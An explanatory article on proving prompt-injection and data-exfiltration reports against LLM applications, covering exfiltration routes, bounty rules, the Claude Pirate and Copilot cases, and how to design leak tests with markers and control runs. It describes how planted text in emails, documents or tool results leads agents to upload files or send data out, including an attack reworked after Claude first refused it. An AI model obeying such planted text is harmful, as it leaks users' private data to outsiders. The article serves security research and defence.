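# Evidence for reports of prompt injection and data exfiltration in LLM applications

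## What these reports claim and why they are hard to prove

An LLM application, such as a chat assistant, mail summariser or coding tool, passes text to a large language model (LLM) and displays or acts on the output. Prompt injection is text that the model treats as instructions even though the text's author has no authority to instruct it. For example, a stranger's email might cause a mail assistant to search the owner's inbox and forward what it finds. Data exfiltration is the movement of data to a party not entitled to it. Security researchers who report flaws in LLM applications often claim both, saying that planted text took control of the application and caused it to leak data.

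Such reports continued in December 2026, when *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three similar methods, collectively named ReLeak, that need no click from the victim. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for LLM applications, for the third year running. That ranking rests mainly on a vote among practitioners. The project also collected 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and on that record alone prompt injection would have missed the top ten, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security vendor Invicti. The project's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean exploits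 reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if many real cases were never recorded for lack of proof.

An attack chain is the sequence of weaknesses that together produce the harm. The corresponding evidence chain is the sequence of records showing that each step happened and led to the next.

### How an LLM application builds its input

Each time an LLM application needs an answer, it assembles one long text, called the context, and the model continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, usually comes first, followed by the user's request. Many applications then search a document store or the web and add what they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (NIST, 2025). In an agent, the model's output can also trigger tools such as web search, email or code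 execution. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends. Users see little of this process, and the context may also hold tool descriptions and internal policy text that never appear on the screen.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the model as evaluating 𝓕(p‖d), where 𝓕 is the model, p is the prompt that describes the task, d is the outside data, and the double bar means that the application joins p and d end to end as one string. Nothing stops an outsider from putting their own instructions into d.

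Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the user's input is added, so the database can't read the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection, because a database engine processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL having a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, which natural language lacks.

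Developers tag each part of the context as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and each tag is meant to carry a level of authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations reflect these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the activations. Because the wording stayed the same, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in an open model, gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags.

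The model inferred who was speaking from how the text sounded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the model confused speakers least and 70% of the time where it confused them most.

Labels and written warnings therefore help but don't create a hard security boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same internal space, unless the architecture enforces a separation. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, and recent models resist far more of them. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 let through none of the browser attacks in 129 test scenarios.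 Neither the proof nor the test result settles an individual report, because a well-defended model can still fail in a particular product, and the general weakness of language models is not evidence that the product leaked data.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions, perhaps to obtain information the application holds but should not show. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secrets in a system prompt and let an automated attacker talk to the application. Each of the three models they tested with default safety settings and no added defence eventually revealed all three secrets.

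In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document, email or web page that the model reads. David C gives the example of a job candidate who, without accessing the recruiter's system, hides a line in their CV telling the model that scores it to approve it. According to Microsoft (2025), the instructions can also arrive in the result of a tool call, or in an image or audio file if the model accepts those, and the attacker can hide them as white text on a white background. The victim is often a user who only asked for a summary.

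A reporter can demonstrate a direct injection alone, with one account. An indirect injection involves an outsider and a victim, so the reporter also has to show that the outsider could get the planted text into the chat. A test in which the reporter pasted the text in doesn't show this.

People often use the term "prompt injection" for jailbreaking too, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's content rules. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term, distinguishes the two. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he complains that developers who confuse them dismiss prompt injection as something that would only embarrass someone else, when it can expose their own users' data.

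### What a leak needs

Prompt injection can lead to data theft when an application has access to private data, takes in text that an outsider controls, and can communicate with the outside. Willison calls these three conditions the "lethal trifecta". *The Framing Gap* (2026) restates them for agents that use tools, where the private data may be a password-like token in the context. If any one condition is missing, planted text can't carry private data to the attacker, though it may still do other damage, such as deleting files.

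Weak reports tend to give the least attention to how the data left the application. A screenshot of an assistant following a stranger's instructions shows that injection worked, but not that any data got out. Microsoft, for one, counts injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact. Code around the model can stop data that the model would have released. Deep and colleagues found that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, while a filter in the application's own code, which blocked any answer containing pieces of the system prompt, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Filters can also fail, however, so the presence of one does not refute a report. *The Framing Gap* describes a guard that had to decode outgoing text before checking it, and it failed every time against an encoding deliberately left out of its design.

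Data can leave by several routes:

- An image address. The model writes an address with the data inside it, the user's browser requests the image, and the attacker's server receives the data with the request. Nobody has to click.
- A link, built in the same way, that the user must click.
- A tool call. The agent fetches a web page, sends a message, fills in a web form or writes to a public code repository.
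- A file upload, sometimes to a service that the application trusts. In a January 2026 case that Willison recorded, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could upload a user's files to Anthropic's own servers, but into an account belonging to the attacker.
- The visible answer, if the person reading it has no right to the data.

Some routes leak very little data at a time. Microsoft notes that an attacker who can observe whether a tool ran could learn one bit each time. Other routes take two steps. In a May 2026 case, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox, and images in that message carried data out once the user opened it. A report that names the wrong route, or none, leads the recipient to look in the wrong place.

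### Who handles a report

The CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for software flaws, describes the usual parties in *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The finder discovers the flaw, and the reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor that made or maintains the product. The deployer is the organisation that runs the product and must install a fix or protect itself in some other way. A coordinator may mediate between them.

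Triage is the recipient's first examination of a report, when they decide whether to accept it, return it for more information or close it. The triager is whoever does this, usually on the vendor's side. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* splits triage into validating the report and ranking it against others. The vendor's programme rules add further conditions.

NIST observes that different organisations often train an LLM, host it and build the application on top of it. Suppose a law firm buys an assistant and connects it to its document store. The firm decides which files the assistant can read, the assistant's maker decides how answers appear on the screen, and a third company may run the model. A leak can depend on all three, and each may hold records that the others lack. The vendor of a hosted product is often also the deployer, so it holds most of the records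 and the reporter can't access them.

Responsibility for a leak is easy to dispute. When Zenity Labs reported that a support ticket could lead the coding tool Cursor to leak a secret token, Cursor's developer called it a known issue and advised users to review the outside tools they connect.

### Why one request and response rarely settle it

A conventional web flaw can be quick to demonstrate. For example, a reporter requests another customer's invoice, the server returns it, and the triager sends the same request and gets the same result. Many web flaws are harder to demonstrate, but this pattern is common enough that triagers rely on it. It fails for LLM applications in four ways.

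One reason these reports are hard to prove is that most applications choose each token partly at random, so the same planted text may work on one run and fail on the next. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. A triager who tried such an attack once would see it fail more than 80% of the time. As models get better at resisting these attacks, honest reports become harder to prove, because an attack that works once in a hundred runs is harder to demonstrate and easier to disbelieve.

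Models also generate plausible but false data. An assistant asked for its hidden instructions may produce a convincing set that nobody wrote, and a list of customer records may be entirely fictional. Even real data can be garbled; NIST cautions that a model revealing personal information may attribute it to the wrong person. An invoice returned through a web flaw is normally a row from a database, but a model's output needs to be confirmed by evidence from outside the model. For this reason, Deep and colleagues gave much more weight in their scoring to unique secret strings than to ordinary phrases that could appear in any answer.

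Reporters also cannot observe some steps of an attack. If an image address carries the data, the request leaves from the user's own browser, where the reporter can record it. If the provider's systems fetch a web page on the model's behalf, the data goes straight from the provider's servers to the attacker's and never passes through the user's device, which makes it a service-side leak. The reporter sees the planted text go in and perhaps something arrive at the far end. What the application retrieved, what the assembled context contained and which tool the model called would appear only in the provider's logs, if it kept them. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, but a reporter cannot know whether a given vendor does.

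Hosted products change without notice. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer through a chain of links. Anthropic has since removed the ability that the attack relied on. In August 2026 Microsoft patched a Copilot flaw on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. A triager can usually fetch an old version of installed software and try the attack again, but can rarely do so with a hosted assistant. Willison also notes that vendors usually block the route by which data leaves, so the model may still follow planted text after the leak has stopped. If an attack fails a week after the report, the product may have been repaired, a different model may be running under the same name, the attack may have failed by chance, or the claim may never have been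 true.

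## Stating the claim and the bar it has to meet

A report with a title like "prompt injection leads to data theft" makes several claims at once, and the attached records often support only the weakest. If the reporter separates them, a missing record is easier to spot, and the triager can accept the part that holds up instead of closing the whole report. In rising order of strength, the claims are:

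1. The model followed planted text.
2. The application reached data it should not have used.
3. The data left.
4. The attack can harm someone other than the tester.
5. An attacker has in fact used it against someone.

The order is only approximate. Planted text that makes an agent delete a stranger's files harms someone even though no data leaves.

### The minimum record for each claim

To show that the model followed planted text, a reporter needs the text as the application received it, the model's full response, and a control run, meaning the same test with the planted text removed. Without the control run, nobody can tell whether the text caused the behaviour. For example, an assistant that opens a link while summarising a web page might have done so even without a hidden sentence telling it to. Reporters often send only a screenshot of a strange answer, which doesn't rule this out. A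 reply in which the assistant claims to have new instructions that it must obey doesn't rule it out either, because that explanation is also generated text and may not reflect the actual cause.

Whether the application should have used the data depends on who asked for it. Sometimes the user has no right to the data, as when an assistant shows one customer another customer's invoice. In indirect injection the user usually does have the right, but an outsider's text makes the application fetch the data. A mail assistant is supposed to read its owner's inbox, so a log entry showing that it did so proves little. At minimum, the report needs a record of a planted marker appearing in the model's output or in a tool call. The marker is a unique random string that the tester puts in the data beforehand. The report also needs the user's actual request and the permissions on the place where the tester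 stored the marker. If the marker appeared earlier in the conversation, the model could have copied it from there.

Reports that lack proof usually offer output that looks private, but the model may have invented it. The rules of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* exclude cases where the model only pretends to run a user's code. Microsoft also doesn't count a leaked system prompt as a vulnerability, even though the prompt may well be genuine.

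A claim that data left the application needs a record from the receiving end. This can be a request containing the marker in the log of the server where the tester had the data sent, or a file containing the marker in the attacker's account. An answer that includes an image address containing the marker shows only that the model prepared a leak, because the browser may have refused to load the image or a filter may have removed the address first. A tool call in the application's log is also not enough, because the call may have failed. A request without the marker shows only that something contacted the server, possibly a security scanner checking the link.

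To show that the attack can harm someone else, a tester needs two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. As the attacker, the tester may use only what an outsider has, such as the victim's email address or a public web page. As the victim, the tester should do only what an ordinary user would do, and record every click. Both accounts have to belong to the tester, since vendors such as Anthropic forbid attacks on other people's accounts.

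People most often mistake a real leak on a single account for proof that an outsider can extract data. In such a leak, the tester planted the text, asked the question and received the data, so it shows only that data can leave the application. Microsoft normally pays nothing for injections that affect only the attacker, or for attacks that need extensive or unlikely actions by the user.

Showing that an attacker has used the weakness on a real person takes records from real use. They must show that an outsider's text reached the application and that someone's data then went to a party not entitled to it. Usually only the vendor or the deployer holds such records. A test cannot replace them, though people often treat a working demonstration as if it could. Text planted on a public website is stronger evidence than a demonstration, but it shows only an attempt to steal data.

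Missing records do not prove that nobody was harmed. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*, Microsoft has warned that prompt abuse can leave "little or no obvious trace" and that attempts to reach sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logging. A vendor's statement that it knows of no attacks is therefore hard to evaluate unless the vendor also explains which logs it searched.

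### What the bounty programmes accept

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws, and its rules set how high on this scale a report must reach. Most programmes require a report to show harm to someone other than the reporter.

In its severity table for AI systems, Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect on other users. A flaw that lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, is critical if the victim has to do nothing and important if the victim has to click something. Microsoft gives no severity rating to an attack that only influences the model's output. Its Copilot programme pays for flaws rated moderate or higher, so a report that proves only that the model followed planted instructions normally earns nothing.

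In the same table, the rating of a leak depends on whose text it exposes. Extracting the system prompt is not a vulnerability, but extracting another user's confidential input is an important one. A reporter who gets a model to print part of its context therefore has to establish where that text came from before the finding can be rated.

When Google launched its AI bug bounty programme in October 2025, it excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists, among Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. The two reports are consistent if Google pays for the harm an injection causes but not for the injection alone. At launch,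 base rewards for flagship products such as Gemini went up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data and $15,000 for extracting sensitive data.

Google directs users to report complaints about what a model says through the feedback button inside the product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the button records details Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem, such as the model version and the user's context. People who submit bounty reports must instead verify the finding themselves and show a clear in-scope threat in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

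OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacker text that can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and cause a harmful action or a leak. OpenAI defines "reliably" as succeeding in at least half of attempts. Its staff may move a report between this programme and the separate security bounty, so a reporter who chooses the wrong form is less likely to lose a valid finding.

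| Programme | What counts | What doesn't | What the reporter has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (revised April 2026) | Taking another user's data, or acting with that user's privileges | Injection that affects only the attacker; system-prompt leaks; a model pretending to run code | A result that reproduces on the latest version, the conversation's ID and the attack vector |
| Google AI products (as launched in October 2025) | Leaks of sensitive data; unauthorised changes to a victim's account or data | Jailbreaks; alignment issues; injection without a listed harm | A verified finding and a clear in-scope threat in plain language |
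| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacking a victim's agent so that it leaks data or does harm | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Reliable reproduction |
| Anthropic bug bounty (May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code; the rules don't name prompt injection | Jailbreaks; harmful content; hallucinations | Reproducible steps and a working proof of concept |

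A flaw can be real and serious even if a programme excludes it. Microsoft, for example, lists as ineligible any pattern for which it is already investigating a broad fix. The triager should therefore distinguish "we could not confirm this" from "we do not pay for this", since the reporter can respond to a failed confirmation with better records but can do little about an exclusion.

Classification also affects payment. Microsoft's Copilot programme pays up to $8,000 for manipulating a model's responses, $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection, and a submission that qualifies for several awards gets the highest. A reporter who has proved that data was exfiltrated should say so in the title, rather than report only an odd response from the model.

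The rules also change often. Microsoft revised its Copilot programme fifteen times between its launch in October 2023 and April 2026. Anthropic promises to judge each report under the policy in force when the reporter disclosed the flaw, so reporters should save a copy of the rules the day they submit.

### A leak closed as a model safety matter

In October 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger had a report rejected because of its category. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the attack. Claude could run code in a sandbox, an isolated computer that by default could reach only a short list of approved internet addresses. One of these was Anthropic's API, which customers use to upload files. Text planted in a document caused Claude to save the user's latest conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's access key, which put the file in the attacker's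 Anthropic account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes.

Rehberger published a narrated video and screenshots of both accounts, which show the attacker's file list empty before the attack. The victim then asks Claude to summarise the document, and a new file appears in the attacker's list, where the attacker can open it. These records cover the first four claims reasonably well, because the planted text came in a document, the victim made an ordinary request, and the data turned up in a different account.

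Rehberger did not record his first success, and Claude then refused the planted text for a while until he reworked it. His post gives no count of attempts and mentions no control run. A control run would have added little, since Claude could only have got the attacker's key from the planted text. The missing count matters more, because a triager who tried the attack once might well have seen it fail.

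Anthropic raised none of this in the reply that Rehberger quotes. It closed the report an hour after he submitted it on 25 October, calling the issue explicitly out of scope, and said it considered the leak a model safety issue. Rehberger objected that the default network settings were a security vulnerability, and wrote: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October he added that Anthropic had confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Techzine also reported that Anthropic had called the closure a mistake. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that the reversal came after Rehberger published his findings, but that doesn't show that publication caused it.

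The policy in force at the time allowed either reading. The version of 7 October 2025, preserved in the policy history of the reporting platform HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026), covered technical vulnerabilities "such as misconfigurations" and excluded adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and "content issues with model prompts and responses". It did not mention prompt injection. Rehberger's attack needed both a document that fools Claude, which looks like a problem with the model, and a sandbox that allows uploads to any customer's account, which looks like a misconfiguration.

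With the "model safety" label, he had no obvious place to go next. The disclosure policy listed an email address for safety concerns and jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which work on any question, and refers technical vulnerabilities back to the disclosure policy.

Stronger evidence of the leak, such as server logs or a hundred successful runs, would probably have changed nothing, because Anthropic did not dispute that the file had reached the attacker's account. Evidence about where the fault lay might have helped. For example, a tester could run the upload code directly in the sandbox, without any planted text, and show that the sandbox accepts a stranger's key. This test doesn't involve the model's judgement, so it isolates a network rule that engineers can fix in ordinary code. Rehberger proposed essentially this fix when he suggested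 that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. His post doesn't reproduce the original submission, so it is unclear how prominently he made this point to the triager.

Even a clean test of the sandbox could not have settled whether Anthropic was obliged to fix the problem for its users. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that outsiders could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, and had advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. A vendor can accept every record in a report and still hold that users are responsible for managing a documented risk. The reporter then has to argue from the vendor's rules and promises that the vendor is responsible.

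Acceptance did not lead to a quick fix either. The Claude Cowork leak of January 2026 used the same upload route. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the leak two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, and described the flaw as acknowledged but not fixed. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that Anthropic then said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

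Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 still separate flaws in "infrastructure and code" from problems with the model's content and responses. A reporter with a similar finding would benefit from naming the faulty component in the first sentence. Under the rules, a report should normally cover one vulnerability, but it can include a chain of several if the reporter needs the chain to demonstrate impact.

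### Why proof of a flaw does not fix its severity

In June 2026 Microsoft published CVE-2026-42824, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026), the security firm Varonis had found a chain of three bugs that could expose a user's emails, calendar details and files after one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10 and labels it "critical", while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

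Both numbers come from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an assessor chooses a value for each of eight properties and a formula converts the choices into a base score. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on a vulnerability tracker, shows that Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database agreed on seven. Both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network, with little difficulty and without an account, and could cause a serious loss of confidentiality. They disagreed on whether a user has to take some action, which Microsoft entered as required and the database entered as not required.

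For a flaw of this type the base score is the sum of an impact term and an exploitability term, rounded up to one decimal place:

- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *U*

The factor *U* is 0.62 if a user has to act and 0.85 if not. Exploitability is therefore about 2.84 or 3.89, and the total is 6.43 or 7.48, which the formula rounds up to 6.5 or 7.5. Whether a user has to click accounts for the whole disagreement, including the step from "medium" to "high".

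A recording of the victim's screen can settle that point, and the published description of the attack supports Microsoft's entry. The National Vulnerability Database made its assessment on 8 June, a week before The Hacker News described the one-click attack. The database's record cites only Microsoft's advisory, whose one-sentence description doesn't mention a click, so the analysts may have had little other information. Automated summaries can add to the confusion. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) includes an AI-generated attack flow that starts with a poisoned email or document, whereas the real attack started with a link. The site labels the flow hypothetical, but a skimming reader could easily mistake it for a finding.

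The "critical" label is harder to explain. In CVSS, "critical" means a score of 9.0 or above, but Microsoft uses its own scale. Under Microsoft's table for AI systems, an attack that needs a click should be rated "important", and Microsoft recorded this flaw as requiring user interaction. Microsoft doesn't explain the higher label, but it calls the table a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. It may also have used a different table, since it classified this flaw as command injection.

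Another assessment, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, appears on a second tracker page, also titled *CVE-2026-42824*. The agency recorded no exploitation, judged that attackers could not automate the attack, and called the technical impact partial. Microsoft also marked the flaw as not exploited. The agency's assessment need not contradict the label "critical", because its method is meant to help defenders decide what to fix first, and an unexploited flaw can wait longer than one already being exploited.

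A reporter can supply the facts these ratings depend on, above all what the victim has to do and what data the attacker can reach. No record can establish which scale the vendor should use, so a report that asks for a "critical" rating should name the scale and quote the rule it relies on.

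## Preparing a test that can prove a leak

A tester has to arrange much of the evidence for a leak before running the attack. A marker added to a mailbox after the data has left won't appear in that data, and a control run weeks later may reach a different model. The tester therefore has to decide in advance what would count as a leak and what else could leave the same traces.

### A fictional mail assistant

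Suppose a company offers webmail with a built-in assistant. The assistant can search the user's mailbox and summarise messages, and it shows its answers in the browser, which loads any images they contain. It can also open web pages from the company's own servers. A tester suspects that a stranger's email could make the assistant send out private data inside an image address. The test needs four things:

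- a victim account, whose mailbox holds only invented mail
- an attacker account, whose user knows nothing about the victim except an email address
- a private message in the victim's mailbox, in this case a made-up hotel confirmation whose booking reference is the planted marker
- a receiving server that the tester owns and uses for nothing else

The victim account should send the hotel confirmation to itself. If the attacker account sent it, the attacker would already know the marker, so the marker reaching the server would not prove a leak. The tester keeps the two accounts in separate browser profiles so that neither profile has access to the other account's login.

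The attacker account then sends the planted email. It instructs the assistant to look up the booking reference and put it into an image address on the receiving server, but the email doesn't contain the reference. As the victim, the tester opens a new conversation and asks for a summary of the day's mail. If the attack works, the assistant finds the hotel confirmation and writes the image address with the reference in it. When the victim's browser requests the image, it sends the reference to the receiving server.

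The type of private data matters too. A model might refuse to repeat a password but pass on a booking reference, so a test with one is weak evidence about the other. If the report claims that passwords can leak, the tester needs a fake password in the mailbox.

The attacker account should also be outside the victim's organisation, because mail systems often filter internal messages less strictly. An email planted from a colleague's account might skip a filter that would have blocked the same email from an outsider.

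Vendors can make such tests easier. HackerOne's *AI Security Bounty Engagement Best Practices* advises companies to offer researchers test accounts and a resettable copy of the product with dummy data. It also recommends freezing non-critical updates during testing. A tester of an ordinary public product has none of this and has to clear old messages and the assistant's saved memories by hand.

### Designing the marker

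A marker should be a string that nobody could produce without reading the private message. Twelve characters drawn at random from the 26 lower-case letters and ten digits give 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, possible strings. If the assistant invents a booking reference in the same format, the chance that it matches the marker is at most one in 4.7 × 10¹⁸, however the assistant guesses.

This calculation holds only if a random number generator chose the marker. People who type "random" keys favour some keys over others. A language model asked for a random code also tends to produce certain codes, and another model might tend to produce the same ones.

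A six-digit code is much weaker, since it has only a million possible values and logs contain many six-digit numbers. If a tester searches records that contain 100,000 unrelated six-digit numbers, the chance that at least one matches the code is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. For a twelve-character marker and a billion unrelated strings, the chance is about two in ten billion.

A plausible name is even weaker evidence, because some names are far more likely than others. If the private message mentions a colleague called Sarah, a model that makes up a colleague may also call her Sarah because the name is common.

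Lower-case letters and digits also pass through web addresses unchanged, whereas browsers re-encode spaces and many punctuation marks. Capital letters can cause trouble if the marker ends up in a server name, where software ignores case.

Models sometimes miscopy long random strings, but a slightly damaged marker is still good evidence. Only 421 strings match the twelve-character marker in at least eleven positions (the marker itself and 35 alternatives for each position), so a random guess would hit one of them about once in 10¹⁶ tries. If the address is cut short and only the first six characters arrive, the chance that a random guess would match them is still only one in 2.2 billion. A search for the exact marker would miss both cases, so the tester should look at every request that reaches the server and report each string exactly as it arrived.

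Each run needs fresh markers, and so does each place where the tester puts one. In the mail example, one marker goes into the private message and another into the receiving address that the planted email contains:

| Run | Marker in the private message | Marker in the receiving address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | k7q2m9x4tb3z | w5d8r1hn6yc0 |
| 2 | p3v9j6e2sf8u | a4g7z0lq5xk1 |

A request containing only w5d8r1hn6yc0 shows that something visited the address from the first planted email. A request that also contains k7q2m9x4tb3z shows that the private message's content left the mailbox. If k7q2m9x4tb3z arrives during the second run, the assistant probably used something left over from the first, such as an old message or a saved memory. A tester who used the same marker in both runs would count this as a second success.

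Markers can also show how far into the mailbox the assistant reached. The tester might put a different marker in the inbox, an archived folder and an attachment, and see which arrive.

The tester has to record when they created each marker and keep this list somewhere the assistant can't search. The vendor can later use the list to search its logs.

The reporter owns the receiving server and could still fake its log. A vendor that doubts the log can settle the matter with a blind test. The vendor puts its own marker in a victim account it controls, lets the reporter send the planted email, and asks which string arrived. Because the reporter has never seen the marker, they can't make up the right answer.

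### Whether the marker reaches the model

Applications often change a document before the model reads it. They may strip the formatting, shorten a long message, or have another model extract the main points, and any of these changes can remove a marker.

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wanted a way to trace a harmful AI agent to the account that runs it. In their method, an authorised investigator plants a marker in something the agent will read, then asks the model's provider to search its logs for the session containing the marker. Like a leak test, this works only if the marker survives from the document to the model's input.

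The researchers put 30 types of marker into 10,000 English web pages and passed the pages through seven kinds of preprocessing that web agents commonly use. Twelve types were visible text, such as an order code or a product number. The other 18 either consisted of invisible characters or were in parts of the page that readers don't normally see, such as comments in the page's code.

Visible markers survived simple rule-based cleaning about 99% of the time. Extraction by a language model was the harshest treatment. Chocron and colleagues report that every visible marker survived it more than 60% of the time, but their detailed table lists two of the twelve below that level, a tracing code at 59% and a coded filename at 52%. The hidden markers fared much worse, surviving between 1% and 47% of the time.

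Among the visible markers, a made-up book number survived extraction 85% of the time, an order confirmation code 80%, and a session code 62%. The extracting model probably kept details a reader might want and discarded those that looked like leftover technical data. A hotel booking reference is therefore a good choice, and it works best in a sentence that gives the assistant a reason to keep it.

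Rewording destroys more markers than extraction does. In a separate test on conversations, nearly every random string reached the model when the text was unchanged, but only about a fifth remained after another model paraphrased it. A mail assistant that works from summaries of older messages could lose markers in the same way.

Some products also remove anything that looks like an identifier, to protect privacy. Chocron and colleagues imitated this by having a second model strip such strings from the pages an agent read while solving hacking exercises. Visible identifiers got through 87% of the time, filenames 90%, and markers in the page's metadata 24%. Each figure comes from a few dozen observations, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

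These figures all describe web pages and conversations, so they are only a rough guide to email. They also cover only the first half of a leak, in which the marker reaches the model. The model still has to copy the marker correctly into an address, and the request has to arrive.

A marker such as a booking reference already looks ordinary in an email, so hiding it would gain little and could make it easier to lose. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) studied documents with hidden identifiers, such as invisible characters or letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. The identifiers survived ordinary handling and routine sanitising in the tests, but the researchers warn that invisible characters and altered spaces are fragile when software standardises the text.

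Another kind of marker contacts a server when someone opens the document. Raz and colleagues note that it fails when a service strips out active content, as AI services typically do. It would also make a leak test unreliable, because the server would record a visit whenever the victim opened the private message, even if the assistant had leaked nothing.

#### What a lost marker means

If no marker arrives, the assistant may have resisted the planted text, or it may never have seen the marker. Suppose the marker reaches the model in 60% of runs. Even an assistant that leaked everything it read would then produce a clean result in 40% of runs, and three clean results in a row about 6% of the time if the losses are independent. If the application always cuts off the part of the message that holds the marker, every run will be clean, and repeating the test will add no evidence that the assistant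 resists the planted text.

The tester can check for this beforehand. In a separate conversation, the tester uses the victim account to ask the assistant for the booking reference in a test message with its own marker. If the assistant quotes the reference correctly, a marker in that position can reach the model. If it can't, the tester should move the marker, perhaps from the end of the message to the first line. The tester should also use the victim's browser to request an address on the receiving server, again with a separate marker, to confirm that the request gets through and that the server records it.

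A lost marker weakens a vendor's statement that the attack failed, so triagers who try to reproduce a leak should make the same two checks before closing the report. It doesn't weaken a positive result, because losing a string cannot make it appear on the server.

### Control runs

Each control run changes one part of the test to remove a different explanation for what reached the receiving server:

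| Control run | What the tester does | Explanation it removes | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injected text | Sends the same email, including the receiving address, without the instructions | The assistant would have sent the data anyway | The private marker arrives |
| No private message | Sends the planted email but leaves the hotel confirmation out of the mailbox | The marker came from somewhere other than the private message | The private marker arrives |
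| Automated visitors | Sends the receiving address in a plain email and doesn't use the assistant | A link-preview service or security scanner made the request | Requests arrive that look like those in the attack run |

For the first control, the tester should replace the instructions with harmless text of about the same length. Removing the whole email would change several things at once, and the assistant might behave differently just because it had one fewer message to summarise.

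In the second control, the tester generates a private marker as usual but never puts it in the mailbox. If that marker reaches the server anyway, the tester has accidentally exposed it, for example by pasting it into the planted email. More often the assistant will send nothing or make up a booking reference. An invented reference is worth recording because it shows what this assistant produces when it has no real data to send.

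The third control is necessary because many programs open links without anyone clicking them. Mail providers visit addresses in incoming messages to check for malware, and chat programs fetch pages to show a preview. The tester sends the address, waits at least as long as an attack run takes, and records every visitor.

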